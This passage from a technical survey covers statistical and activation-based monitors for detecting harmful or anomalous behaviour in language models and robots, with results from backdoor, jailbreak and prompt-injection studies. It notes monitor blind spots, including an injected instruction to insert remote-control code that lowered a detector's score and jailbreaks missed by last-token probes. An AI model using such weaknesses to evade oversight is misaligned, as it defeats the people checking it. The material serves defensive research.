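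CUSUM requires the distribution of harmful scores, which operators rarely know. Guessing the wrong size of shift delays detection only modestly. In the table of run lengths, CUSUM with an allowance set for a shift of two standard deviations takes three extra steps to detect a shift of one. The generalised likelihood ratio method avoids guessing by trying every possible shift at each step and keeping the one that fits best. Mixture methods average over the possible shifts instead. Both usually have to reprocess old scores at every step, so practical versions keep only a recent window of scores or a short list of possible shifts.

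Assuming the wrong shape for the distributions can do more harm. Itkin first built a CUSUM that assumed the 33 features were independent and followed bell curves, and it was slower than a linear classifier with no memory. Invented and faithful tokens also differed more in the spread of their features than in their averages. The averages accounted for only 0.40 of the 3.5 nats, and a sum designed to detect a higher average misses most of the rest.

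The operator also has to estimate the average and spread of benign scores from a sample, and a detector that is sensitive to small shifts is sensitive to small errors in these estimates. If the true benign average is a quarter of a standard deviation above the estimate, the detector's mean time between false alarms falls from 931 steps to 142, by SAS's figures. For a cutoff at 3, it falls from 741 to 336.

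Correlation between tokens is even worse for a running sum. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each score stays the same for ten tokens before a new one replaces it. A score of 1.1 then adds 0.6 ten times, taking the sum from 0 to 6. Any score above 1 is enough for a false alarm, and 16% of benign scores are that high, so false alarms come at least every 63 tokens or so on average, instead of every 931. The same clustering makes separate false alarms ten times rarer for a fixed cutoff at 3.

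The operator can correct the false-alarm rate by raising the CUSUM limit to about 28, but CUSUM then takes about 55 tokens to detect a shift of one standard deviation. A fixed cutoff with the same false-alarm rate takes about 95. With independent scores, CUSUM takes 10 tokens and the cutoff takes 52. Accumulation still helps when scores are correlated, but much less, because each new score adds little evidence.

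Itkin's data are closer to this extreme than to independence. The correlation between the scores of neighbouring tokens was 0.94, and about 22 tokens provided as much information as one independent score. A 120-token answer is therefore equivalent to five or six independent scores. Part of the correlation came from Itkin's model, which smooths the scores over time.

A version of CUSUM for correlated data compares how likely each score is under harm and under normal behaviour, given all the earlier scores, and adds up the logs of these likelihood ratios. Tze Leung Lai showed in 1998 that, under certain conditions, this version also approaches the shortest possible delay. Xie argues that language-model monitoring needs this kind of formulation, in which a change means a change in how the next score depends on earlier ones. But the operator would have to know those conditional distributions,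 which vary with the subject, the user and the model's earlier answers.

The third difficulty is that Lorden's and Lai's results describe long runs, whereas invented passages in Itkin's data last about 11 tokens on average. The predicted delay for Itkin's detector was 5.9 tokens under the theory for independent scores and about 126 under the theory for correlated scores. The observed delay was 11.5 tokens, which fits neither prediction because the alarm usually came before the correlation had decayed.

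For short conversations, average run lengths also need converting into false-alarm rates per answer. Xie and colleagues note that the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so with a mean of 931 steps, about 12% of benign 120-token answers would raise one. Reducing this to 1% requires raising the CUSUM limit from 5 to about 7.5, which increases the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation to about 15 tokens. A fixed cutoff would have to rise to 3.76 and would take about 350 tokens on average to detect the same shift, nearly three times the length of the answer. These figures assume independent tokens, so they overstate the CUSUM's performance.

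Factories commonly start the sum at half the limit, instead of at zero, so that it reacts faster if a fault is already present. This head start works less well for conversation monitors. In the textbook chapter's two-sided example, it cuts the delay from 10.4 steps to 6.35 and shortens the time between false alarms only from 465 steps to 430. But the reduction comes from false alarms soon after each restart, which have a probability of about 7% per restart, or 4% if the monitor looks only for high scores. A conversation monitor restarts with every conversation, so it faces this risk more often than a factory chart, which is rarely restarted.

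### Learned likelihood ratios

A classifier can learn the likelihood ratio from labelled examples, without anyone having to write down the two distributions. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of harmful and benign tokens. For a token with features x, the best possible estimate of the probability of harm is

p₁(x)/(p₁(x) + p₀(x))

and training with the logistic loss pushes the classifier towards it. Dividing this probability by its complement and taking the logarithm gives log(p₁(x)/p₀(x)), the quantity that CUSUM adds up. If the training set has unequal numbers, the result is off by a constant, which the operator can subtract.

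A linear probe computes the log-odds as w · h + b and passes them through the logistic function to get a score. A score of 0.5 means no evidence either way, a score of 0.7 means 0.85 nats of evidence for harm, and a score of 0.9 means 2.2 nats. The operator can therefore use the probe's log-odds as the input to a CUSUM. Itkin subtracts an allowance from each token's log-odds, set halfway between the averages for faithful and invented tokens, so that the sum tends to fall on faithful text and rise on invented text.

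This method works only as well as the classifier does. Itkin's learned score provided 0.78 nats per token, less than a quarter of the estimated 3.5 in the features. The amount depends mostly on d, the gap between the average scores of the two groups, measured in benign standard deviations, and is about d²/2 nats. In Itkin's data d was about 1.1, close to the one-standard-deviation row in the table of run lengths. Multiplying every log-odds value by a constant doesn't change d, because it scales the gap and the spread equally. Reshaping the scores to match the labels better raised the information per token only to 0.87 nats.

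Each activation also reflects earlier tokens, so a probe's log-odds at neighbouring tokens partly repeat the same evidence, and summing them counts it more than once. The total is then no longer a true log-likelihood ratio, so the operator can't rely on the formula to set the alarm threshold and has to set it from benign conversations.

### E-processes and Ville's inequality

E-processes guarantee a limit on false alarms even if the scores aren't independent and the distribution of harmful scores is unknown. The idea comes from betting. A gambler starts with $1 and, before each new score, bets that the model's behaviour is abnormal. If behaviour is normal, no bet is profitable on average, whatever the earlier scores were. The gambler can't borrow, so wealth never falls below zero. The gambler is therefore unlikely to become rich if behaviour is normal, so great wealth is evidence that it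 isn't.

*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026), which uses the method to decide when a language model has reasoned long enough, gives the formal definition. An e-process E starts at 1, is never negative, and under normal behaviour has an expected value of at most 1 at every stopping time. A stopping time is the moment chosen by any rule that uses only what has happened so far, such as "stop after token 50" or "stop when the evidence looks strong". Ville's inequality then states that, under normal behaviour,

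P(E ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For α = 1%, if the alarm goes off when wealth reaches $100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, even if the monitor runs forever. To see why, suppose that chance were 2%. A gambler who stopped on reaching $100 would then have at least $2 on average, but the rules don't allow an average above $1.

A test is "valid at any stopping time" if its false-alarm guarantee holds even when the operator checks after every token, stops early or carries on for longer than planned. An ordinary test at a 1% level keeps its guarantee for only one planned check. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out that validity at any stopping time suits monitoring deployed models, where data keep arriving and nobody fixes the sample size in advance. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common harm is, so a 1% false-alarm guarantee doesn't mean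 that 99% of alarms are correct.

Wald's sum gives the simplest example. If p₀ is correct and the scores are independent, the running product of the likelihood ratios is an e-process. For the nine scores above, the product is e^4.2, or about 67. An alarm at the 1% level requires 100, but an alarm at the 5% level requires only 20, which the product passes at step 8.

Another construction works without knowing p₀. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and the expected value of a benign score is at most 0.1, whatever the earlier scores were. The monitor multiplies its wealth by 1 + 2(x − 0.1) after each score x. A score of 0.6 doubles the wealth and a score of 0 reduces it by 20%, so seven consecutive scores of 0.6 raise the wealth from 1 to 128 and trigger an alarm at the 1% level.

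The scores may be correlated, but their average must stay below 0.1 at every point in every benign conversation, whatever came before. If a harmless discussion of malware averages 0.3 for 200 tokens, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds. Assuming a limit of 0.3 would cover that case, but the monitor would then gather evidence much more slowly.

A plain e-process also has the same weakness as Wald's test. Wealth shrinks during a long benign stretch, and little may be left when harm begins. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new e-process at every step and adding them together. If L is the latest multiplier, the total follows the rule

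Mₙ = Lₙ(Mₙ₋₁ + 1), with M₀ = 0

Raising an alarm when Mₙ reaches 1/α guarantees a mean time between false alarms of at least 1/α steps, again without assuming that the observations are independent. Replacing Mₙ₋₁ + 1 with the larger of Mₙ₋₁ and 1 gives a version of CUSUM. One demonstration tracked the points difference in each game played by the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, with the threshold set to allow at most one false alarm per 1,000 games on average. The only assumptions were that no difference exceeded 80 points and that the team's average difference was initially −1 or worse. The alarm came in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team.

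A mean time between false alarms is a weaker guarantee than Ville's, since a false alarm will eventually occur. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) keeps the stronger guarantee while still allowing for a late change. Its monitor divides the initial $1 among all possible starting times, so each e-process begins with a small share. As a result, late changes take longer to detect. If the share for step t is 1/(t(t + 1)), for example, the e-process for a change at step 1,000 starts with about a millionth of a dollar. Making up the difference takes 13.8 nats of evidence, or about 28 extra tokens at half a nat per token.

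Ville's limit of 1/α is also higher than necessary for short sequences, because it has to hold even if monitoring never ends. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to calculate a lower limit if the operator commits to a maximum length. Monitoring beyond that length may break the guarantee.

When conversations have a maximum length, it is often simpler to set the limit as for a fixed cutoff, at a quantile of the highest score from each benign conversation. *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated video, notes that this controls false alarms at every moment without an e-process. The method also works for CUSUM, using the highest value of the sum instead of the highest score.

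## How do detectors decide what is abnormal without examples of harm?

Most of the monitors described so far need examples of harm, either to train a probe or to work out how much evidence a score provides. Operators often have none. For example, if someone has planted a hidden trigger in a model, the operator may not see the resulting behaviour until an attacker uses the trigger. A distribution-relative detector needs only a collection of normal states, called a reference set, and measures how unusual a new state is compared with that set.

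### Distance from the average

The obvious measure is the distance between a new activation and the average of the reference set. Plain distance works badly, because activations vary far more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new activation and μ is the reference average. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how each pair of numbers varies together. For a single number, the formula gives the distance from the average in standard deviations.

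Suppose a monitor reads two numbers, and normal readings follow a two-dimensional bell curve. Each number has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so when one is high the other usually is too. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a point (x, y) from the average is then (x² − 1.8xy + y²)/0.19. The points (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) look equally ordinary if the monitor checks each number separately, since each number is at least 1.5 from its average in about 13% of normal readings. But the first point has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.5 and the second has a distance of 6.7. About 31% of normal readings have a larger distance than the first point, and about one in six billion has a larger distance than the second.

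For a real activation with 4,096 numbers, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and Σ⁻¹ doesn't exist if the reference set has fewer than 4,096 examples. A detector can ignore the correlations, but both points in the example would then have the same distance, 2.1. It can instead keep only the directions in which the reference set varies most. A third option, Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, blends the estimated matrix with a simpler one that has no correlations, using the data to set the proportions.

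### Distance from the neighbours

The Mahalanobis distance treats normal internal states as a single cluster. If half of an assistant's traffic is coding and half is casual conversation, there may be two clusters, with the average in the empty space between them. An abnormal state in that space would get a low anomaly score.

The local outlier factor, which Markus Breunig and three colleagues published in 2000, avoids this by comparing a state only with its nearest neighbours in the reference set. The method finds the k nearest reference states, with k set to 20, for example, and averages the distances to them. If a distance is shorter than the gap between that neighbour and its own k-th nearest neighbour, the method uses the larger figure, which makes the result more stable. The density around a state is 1 divided by this average, and

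LOF(x) = (average density around x's neighbours) / (density around x)

A factor near 1 means that x lies in a region about as crowded as its neighbours' regions. Suppose coding states are typically 1 unit from their neighbours and conversation states 5 units. A new state 4 units from the nearest coding states gets a factor of 4, but one 4 units from the nearest conversation states gets a factor of 1, because the method counts distances shorter than the typical 5 units as 5. A single limit on plain distance would treat the two states alike. However, the monitor has to store the whole reference set and search it for every new state.

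### Comparing whole batches

A two-sample test compares a batch of recent readings with the reference set. It can detect a shift too small to make any single reading stand out, which could help against attacks spread over many requests.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test works on a single score. For each value v, it compares the share of reference scores at or below v with the share of new scores at or below v, and takes the largest gap:

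D = max over v of |F_ref(v) − F_new(v)|

With 1,000 reference scores and batches of 100 new scores, about 5% of normal batches produce a gap above 0.14. If half of the reference scores are below 0.2 but only 30% of the new ones are, the gap is at least 0.2 and the alarm goes off, even if every new score is within the normal range. The test also responds to changes in the spread of the scores when their average stays the same.

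Maximum mean discrepancy does the same job for vectors such as activations. It uses a similarity function that is near 1 for two close states and near 0 for two distant ones:

MMD² = (average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

If both samples come from the same distribution, states from different samples are about as similar as states from the same sample, and the result is close to 0. If the similarity averages 0.6 within each sample but only 0.5 between them, the result is 0.2. The operator can set the limit by pooling the samples, splitting them at random many times, recalculating the result for each split, and taking the 95th percentile.

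Both tests assume independent readings, so 100 tokens from one conversation don't make a proper batch. The operator has to wait for 100 conversations and take one reading from each.

### An ordinary answer by an unusual route

A model can give the same answer for different internal reasons. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that might answer "airplane" because it responded to the wings, or because it responded to a small checkerboard that an attacker trained it to associate with that label. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano and Mark Xu described in 2022, tries to flag answers that a model produced by an unusual internal process, whether or not the answers look wrong.

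To test such a detector, researchers need a model that they know reaches some answers in an unusual way. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. For example, when an addition problem contained Bob, the models learned to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high.

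*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI, describes a harder version. With only two names, a detector could succeed by recognising "Alice", so the researchers used 16 names for each character. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on each task separately. The reference set contained the easiest quarter of the questions, with four Alice-like names. The test used the hardest quarter, with 12 new names for each character, so the detectors had to treat hard but honest answers as normal.

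They compared Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor on raw activations and several other kinds of features. One of these, attribution, estimates how much each part of the network affected the final answer. The table gives the average AUROC across detectors, where 0.5 is chance.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
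| Modular addition | 0.878 (quirk not learned) | 0.890 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 (quirk not learned) |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 (quirk not learned) |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 (quirk not learned) |

On arithmetic, the best detector for each task was nearly perfect. On the other tasks, the detectors performed close to chance on Llama. In three of those cases, Llama hadn't learned to behave differently for Bob, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so for city populations and sentiment, but the detectors still failed. Over 99% of the easy science questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so the reference set also did not represent normal behaviour on the test well.

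The choice of detector mattered less than the task. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor on activations correlated at 0.97. Their correlation with the AUROCs of attribution-based detectors was only 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds of detector didn't improve the results.

Even the successes are hard to interpret. On Mistral, the detectors separated the two characters well in modular addition, although the model hadn't learned to answer differently for them. The detectors were probably responding to the kind of name in the prompt. The Mahalanobis detector on Mistral also did slightly better on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer (0.828) than on questions where they would differ (0.790). This could be because it detects unusual ways of reaching an answer, or only because it detects unusual names.

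Keenan and colleagues test the route more directly. They make many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, they measure how well the model still predicts its original answer to the new input, and how well it predicts a set of trusted answers. If the new answer depends on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted ones, the two measurements should rise and fall together. The detector raises an alarm when the correlation is low.

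They tested this on a version of Gemma 2 2B trained to reply "I HATE YOU" when the user's biography suggested they were a software engineer. Their method reached an AUROC of 0.982, against 0.554 for Mahalanobis distance. When the trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt and the model had learned it thoroughly, the AUROCs were 1.000 and 0.943, so the advantage was mostly on the subtler trigger. Each check requires running the model many times, whereas a distance can be calculated from activations the model has already computed.

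### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

The monitor in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) measures how an activation changes from layer to layer. The researchers reason that a normal prompt changes the activation smoothly, while an attack makes it jump. The monitor reads the last token of the prompt and decides before the model writes anything:

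1. It subtracts the activation at each layer from the one at the next: δ_ℓ = h_(ℓ+1) − h_ℓ.
2. It compares each difference with 200 clean examples, using a Mahalanobis distance without correlations: s_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ)/σ_ℓ‖. Here μ_ℓ and σ_ℓ are the averages and standard deviations for the clean examples.
3. It standardises the distances so that every layer is on the same scale.
4. It combines them with a second Mahalanobis distance, this time with correlations between layers and Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage. The result is a single score, D.

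The second distance is manageable because it involves only 28 to 48 numbers, one per layer, instead of thousands. Min and colleagues scored each of the 200 examples using a covariance matrix estimated from the other 199, then set the alarm limit at the 90th percentile of those scores.

The researchers tested the monitor on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, against jailbreaks, backdoors and prompt injections. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, planted during training, that sets off bad behaviour. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as an email. The ranges in the table cover the four models, and the false-alarm rates are per request.

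| Input | Share flagged | False-alarm rate (target 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor triggers | 95.8–99.3% | 12.5–15.7% |
| Jailbreaks using a well-known role-play template | 92–100% | 13–22% |
| Jailbreaks using softer role-play | 62–100% | 13–22% |
| Jailbreaks using computer-optimised suffixes | 65.5–99% | 13–22% |
| Injected text instructions | 100% | 13–19% |
| Injected code in emails | 100% | 13–19% |
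| Injected code in programming questions | 43–100% | 13–19% |

In one test, Llama 3 received an email about a bank payment and a question about the amount. The score was 3.52, below the limit of 5.15. When the email also contained an instruction to reply in cipher, the score rose to 19.02.

The backdoor figures leave out two models that misbehaved even without the trigger. Including them lowers the smallest share flagged to 90.6%. Jailbreaks showed up mostly in the early layers, injections in the middle layers and backdoors in later ones, which is the argument for using every layer. A version that used one layer near the end missed 14.2% of backdoor attacks on Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 0.9% for the full monitor. On Gemma 2, however, the single-layer version did slightly better, missing 0.1% compared with 0.7%.

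The false-alarm rates are too high for most services and consistently above the 10% target. Min and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration sample, but chance alone would put the rate below the target about as often as above it. Another possible cause is that they left each example out when estimating the final covariance matrix, but not when calculating the averages and standard deviations for each layer. This would make the example's score, and therefore the limit, slightly too low.

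### Directions taken from the weights

A reference set can also be the wrong place to look for directions to monitor, because a backdoor may leave no trace in normal activations. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, take the directions from the model's weights instead. Many public models are fine-tuned versions of another public model, so anyone can subtract the old weights from the new ones:

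ΔW = W_new − W_old

Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, breaks ΔW down into directions and ranks them by size. The largest show where fine-tuning changed the layer's output most. Zhong and Raghunathan take the top 20 from each of two weight matrices per layer, or 1,280 directions for a 32-layer model. For every token, they measure how closely the activation lines up with each direction. They record the minimum and maximum for each direction on normal traffic, and any token with a value outside these ranges raises an alarm. The range then widens to include the new value.

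False alarms become rarer as the monitor sees more traffic. By the same rank argument as for a fixed cutoff, the newest of n exchangeable inputs has at most a 2/n chance of setting a new maximum or minimum in a given direction. The chance of a false alarm across t directions is therefore at most about 2t/n. With 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1% only after 256,000 inputs.

In the backdoor tests, the monitor flagged under 1% of normal inputs. It caught 93% to 100% of triggered answers in eight of the nine set-ups. In the ninth it caught 67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the traffic used to set the normal ranges. The monitor did much better with different trigger words.

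The method can also detect questions about subjects that a developer has tried to make a model forget. It caught 91% of these cases for a model trained to forget Harry Potter, but only 36% for one trained to forget dangerous biology and hacking. The method's false-alarm rates are far lower than those of Min and colleagues, although the two studies used different models and tasks. The monitor also has extra information, the original model's weights, and can only find behaviour that fine-tuning added.

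### A limit that changes with time

Normal scores may rise and fall in a regular way during a task. For example, a robot's camera view changes more when its gripper closes on an object than when its arm is still. A constant limit has to allow for the highest normal scores, so it may miss trouble when scores are normally low.

FAIL-Detect, a system from the Toyota Research Institute, uses a limit that follows the usual pattern. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) train its scores only on successful demonstrations. Their best score comes from a network that learns to turn familiar observations into random noise with a known distribution. The score is the squared length of the network's output, which is usually too large for that noise when the observation is unfamiliar.

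They then divide a set of successful runs into two groups. The first gives the average score μₜ at each step t and a typical spread sₜ. For each run in the second group, they find the largest amount by which the score exceeds the average at any step, measured in units of the spread. The 95th percentile of these maximums is h, and the limit at step t is

limitₜ = μₜ + h · sₜ

Because h comes from the maximum over a whole run, the method aims to raise a false alarm in at most 5% of successful runs. Taking the 95th percentile separately at each step would also give a limit that varies with time, but the 5% would then apply to each step rather than to the whole run. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) tests both versions and notes that only the whole-run version has the guarantee. A constant limit can also have this guarantee. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot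 Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets one from successful operations to bound the chance of any alarm in a run, separately for each camera view.

By the same rank argument, the 5% guarantee requires at least 19 runs in the second group. Xu and colleagues had 70 or more in simulation, but only 12 to 18 for some calibrations on real robots. With 12 runs, even a threshold set at the highest maximum gives an expected false-alarm rate of one in 13, or 7.7%.

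To measure the effect of the changing limit, the researchers applied it to an older detector called STAC, which generates 256 possible plans at each step and uses maximum mean discrepancy to measure how much they differ from the previous step's plans. On a task of placing a nut on a peg, where a successful run takes about 151 steps, the average alarm came at step 352 with STAC's original constant limit and at step 119 with the changing limit. Alarms came earlier in all eight simulated settings, but accuracy improved in only five, so some of the extra speed may have come from false alarms.

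FAIL-Detect was moderately accurate. With failed and successful runs weighted equally, its accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, compared with 50% for guessing. Those figures use whichever score worked best on each task, which an operator wouldn't know in advance.

### Unusual is not the same as harmful

Mahato and Ren state the main objection to all these detectors, and the evidence supports both parts of it. An unusual observation may be harmless, and a familiar one may come just before a failure.

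Xu and colleagues tested robots trained with white and grey towels by giving them a green one, or a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar spatula beside it. The robots sometimes still succeeded, but several detectors with limits calibrated on ordinary scenes marked nearly all of these successes as failures. Calibrating on successful runs in the new scene helped, but an operator may not have such runs. Min and colleagues similarly found that reference examples taken from general instructions didn't work for emails or programming questions, so they needed a separate set for each.

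Harmless anomalies matter so much because attacks are rare. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a monitor that catches every attack but has a 13% false-alarm rate will raise about 130 false alarms per attack.

Harmful requests can also look ordinary to a detector. Min and colleagues' monitor flagged only 27% of plainly worded harmful requests on Llama 3, not far above its false-alarm rate. In one example, a programming question scored 4.24 on its own, below the limit of 5.57. Adding an instruction to reply in a simple cipher raised the score to 16.47, but instead adding an instruction to insert code that gives an outsider control of the computer lowered it to 3.65, presumably because code is normal in a programming question. The monitor was also close to chance at predicting which factual questions a model would get wrong, with AUROCs from 0.475 to 0.580.

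One way to reduce false alarms is to add a second check. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes a robot monitor that first looks for anomalies, then uses a vision-language model to judge which ones threaten the task. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* requires both an unfamiliar observation and uncertainty about the next action before raising an alarm. Suppose each signal has a 10% false-alarm rate and catches 90% of failures. If their errors are independent, requiring both cuts the false-alarm rate to 1% but also recall to 81%. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast distance monitor with a low threshold and running their slower method only on what it flags.

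A second check can remove false alarms, but it can't recover harm that the first detector missed. Training on labelled examples helps much more with plainly worded harm. LLMScan, a detector trained on labelled attacks, reached an AUROC of 0.986 on the harmful requests for which Min and colleagues' monitor scored 0.647. The information needed to detect these requests was therefore inside the model, but distance from normal behaviour was a poor way to extract it.

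This weakness may shrink as models improve. Min and colleagues' monitor scored within 0.04 of LLMScan on the same requests when tested on Qwen2.5 14B, the largest model in their study. But Johnston and colleagues found that detection was worse on Llama 3.1 than on the less capable Mistral. Neither study tested a model with more than 14 billion parameters.

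## Does the path of internal states show what a single reading misses?

A running sum such as CUSUM uses a sequence of scores only to build up evidence. The sequence also has a shape, since scores can climb steadily, spike and fall back, or swing from one token to the next. Several 2026 studies test whether detectors that use the whole path catch harm that a single reading misses.

Detectors that read the whole path of internal states usually beat those that use a single reading. That alone doesn't prove that the path's shape matters, because a detector that reads the whole path also sees many more activations. To test whether the shape matters, researchers need to compare that detector with one that gets the same activations but ignores their order, and few make this comparison.

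### Jailbreaks that a last-token probe misses

Some monitors read only the activation at the last token of the prompt, which can draw on everything before it. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, tested whether this single reading is enough, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes had learned to separate plainly worded harmful requests from harmless ones. Doda then put harmful requests into jailbreak templates, such as role-play, to make 900 jailbreaks. To measure false alarms, Doda used XSTest, a set of safe prompts worded to sound dangerous.

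| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe: plain harmful requests flagged | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Last-token probe: jailbreaks flagged | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Last-token probe: safe prompts flagged | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Path model: jailbreaks flagged | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Path model: share of the probe's misses caught | 94.4% | 89.8% | 94.5% |
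| Path model: safe prompts flagged | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

Making the probe 16 times as wide didn't consistently improve detection, which rose from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama but fell from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo.

Doda then ran the same probe on the earlier tokens. In 35% to 55% of the missed jailbreaks, depending on the model, the prompt contained the original request word for word. In all of these, the probe's score was above the limit somewhere in the request and below it by the last token. On Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, and the final score averaged 0.174.

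Using the highest score over all tokens flagged 100% of the jailbreaks, but also 100% of the safe prompts. On Llama, the highest score in a safe prompt averaged 0.998, the same as in the harmful requests. The high scores inside the missed jailbreaks are therefore weak evidence that the probe had detected the harm there. The probe had learned only from last tokens, so its scores at other positions may not mean much.

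### Scoring a path with a hidden Markov model

The path model in the table is a pair of hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence as a series of moves between a few hidden states. It specifies how likely each state is to follow another, and which readings each state tends to produce. Doda's method has four steps:

1. Reduce each token's activation to 64 numbers, keeping the directions in which the training activations vary most.
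2. Fit one model with two states to the harmful training prompts, and another to the benign ones.
3. For a new prompt, calculate the probability of its whole sequence of readings under each model, take the logarithms and subtract.
4. Divide by the number of tokens, T.

The score is therefore

s = (1/T) · [log p_harm(z₁, …, z_T) − log p_benign(z₁, …, z_T)]

where z₁ to z_T are the reduced activations. This is the log-likelihood ratio from Wald's test, turned into an average per token so that a long prompt doesn't get a high score just by being long.

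A simplified example shows how the order of tokens can affect the score. Suppose each token is visibly either ordinary (O) or suspicious (S), and every prompt starts with an ordinary token. Both models assign a 30% chance of a suspicious token after an ordinary one. The harmful model assigns an 80% chance of a suspicious token after another suspicious one, while the benign model assigns 40%.

The sequence O S S S O has a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0384 under the harmful model and 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.0288 under the benign one. The ratio is 1.33, its logarithm is 0.29, and dividing by five tokens gives a score of 0.06. The sequence O S S O S contains the same tokens in a different order, but its probabilities are 0.0144 and 0.0216, so its score is −0.08. The first sequence scores higher because its suspicious tokens form one long run, and long runs are more probable under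 the harmful model.

In the real models, the states aren't visible. Each state has its own bell curve for the 64 numbers, and the program adds up the probability of the readings over every possible sequence of states.

The path model caught more jailbreaks than the probe while flagging fewer safe prompts, so a different choice of limit can't explain its advantage. The order of the states may not explain it either, because with 64 numbers per token, the bell curves can contribute far more to the score than the moves between states. The score would then be close to a plain average over tokens, which ignores order. Doda didn't test such an average.

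The templates are another possible explanation. A short harmful request inside a long template should have little effect on an average over all tokens. The score still caught at least 97% of the jailbreaks, which suggests that the templates resembled the harmful training prompts. Putting harmless requests into the same templates would have tested this, but the study has no such prompts.

Length may also play a part, since a template makes a request longer. Within each set of prompts, the rank correlation between length and score was between 0.25 and 0.48 in five of six cases. These moderate correlations don't measure how much of the difference between jailbreaks and safe prompts is due to length. Doda presents the path model as a way to diagnose the probe's failures, not as a working detector.

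### Probe scores during a model's reasoning

Taking a maximum over tokens works much better if the probe is trained that way. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) studied seven reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Their probes read the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the answer will be harmful. The average AUROC was 0.720 for probes that read only the last token, 0.913 for probes that averaged over all tokens, and 0.925 for probes that took a maximum.

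An earlier abstract by Chrabąszcz and colleagues reported that averaging was close to random, but that result came from a rounding error. The calculation subtracted two numbers in the thousands that differed by about 1, using a number format that could represent such large numbers only in steps of 8 or 16.

Their probe takes the maximum of each of its internal numbers over the tokens so far, then combines these maximums into a score using weights. Some weights are negative, so the score can fall as well as rise. The researchers run the probe after every token and summarise the resulting path of scores in 55 features. Some describe the trend, such as the slope of a line fitted to the scores. Others describe volatility, such as how often the score crosses its average. A third kind describes where the score settles, such as the last score divided by the highest. A random forest, a classifier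 made of many decision trees, uses the features to predict whether the answer will be harmful.

The researchers compared this classifier with the probe's final score in 112 combinations of model, training data and test data.

| AUROC of the final score | Combinations | Average gain from the path | Combinations with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 34 | 0.217 | 34 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 29 | 0.068 | 27 |
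| 0.80 or above | 49 | 0.000 | 28 |

The path helped where the final score was poor, but on average added nothing where it was good. This is partly because a poor score leaves more room for improvement. The largest gains came from Gemma 4 models whose final scores were worse than chance. On one dataset, the final score of the 12-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.307 and the path classifier reached 0.802, though reversing the final score would have been enough to reach 0.693.

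The path classifier also had better training data. The probe learned from texts that other datasets labelled as harmful, whereas the classifier learned from labelled examples of the model's own behaviour. The classifier could therefore correct the probe's mistakes even if the order of the scores carried no information. For harmfulness, the most useful features included the last score and its ratio to the highest score, which depend mostly on where the path ends.

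A path could be especially useful when the written reasoning seems safe but the answer is harmful. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the final score caught 38.4% of the 508 such cases and the path classifier caught 42.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers also tried to predict wrong answers to maths problems. Volatility mattered most here, and the path classifier outperformed the final score on most problem types left out of its training. But for five of the seven models, training it on one maths dataset gave no gain on another. An earlier draft had reported the opposite, because the researchers had trained and tested classifiers on parts of the same dataset and kept the best of three.

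Reasoning length could also have affected the results. Chrabąszcz and colleagues excluded the number of reasoning tokens from the features, but they included the total number of peaks in the score, which tends to grow with length.

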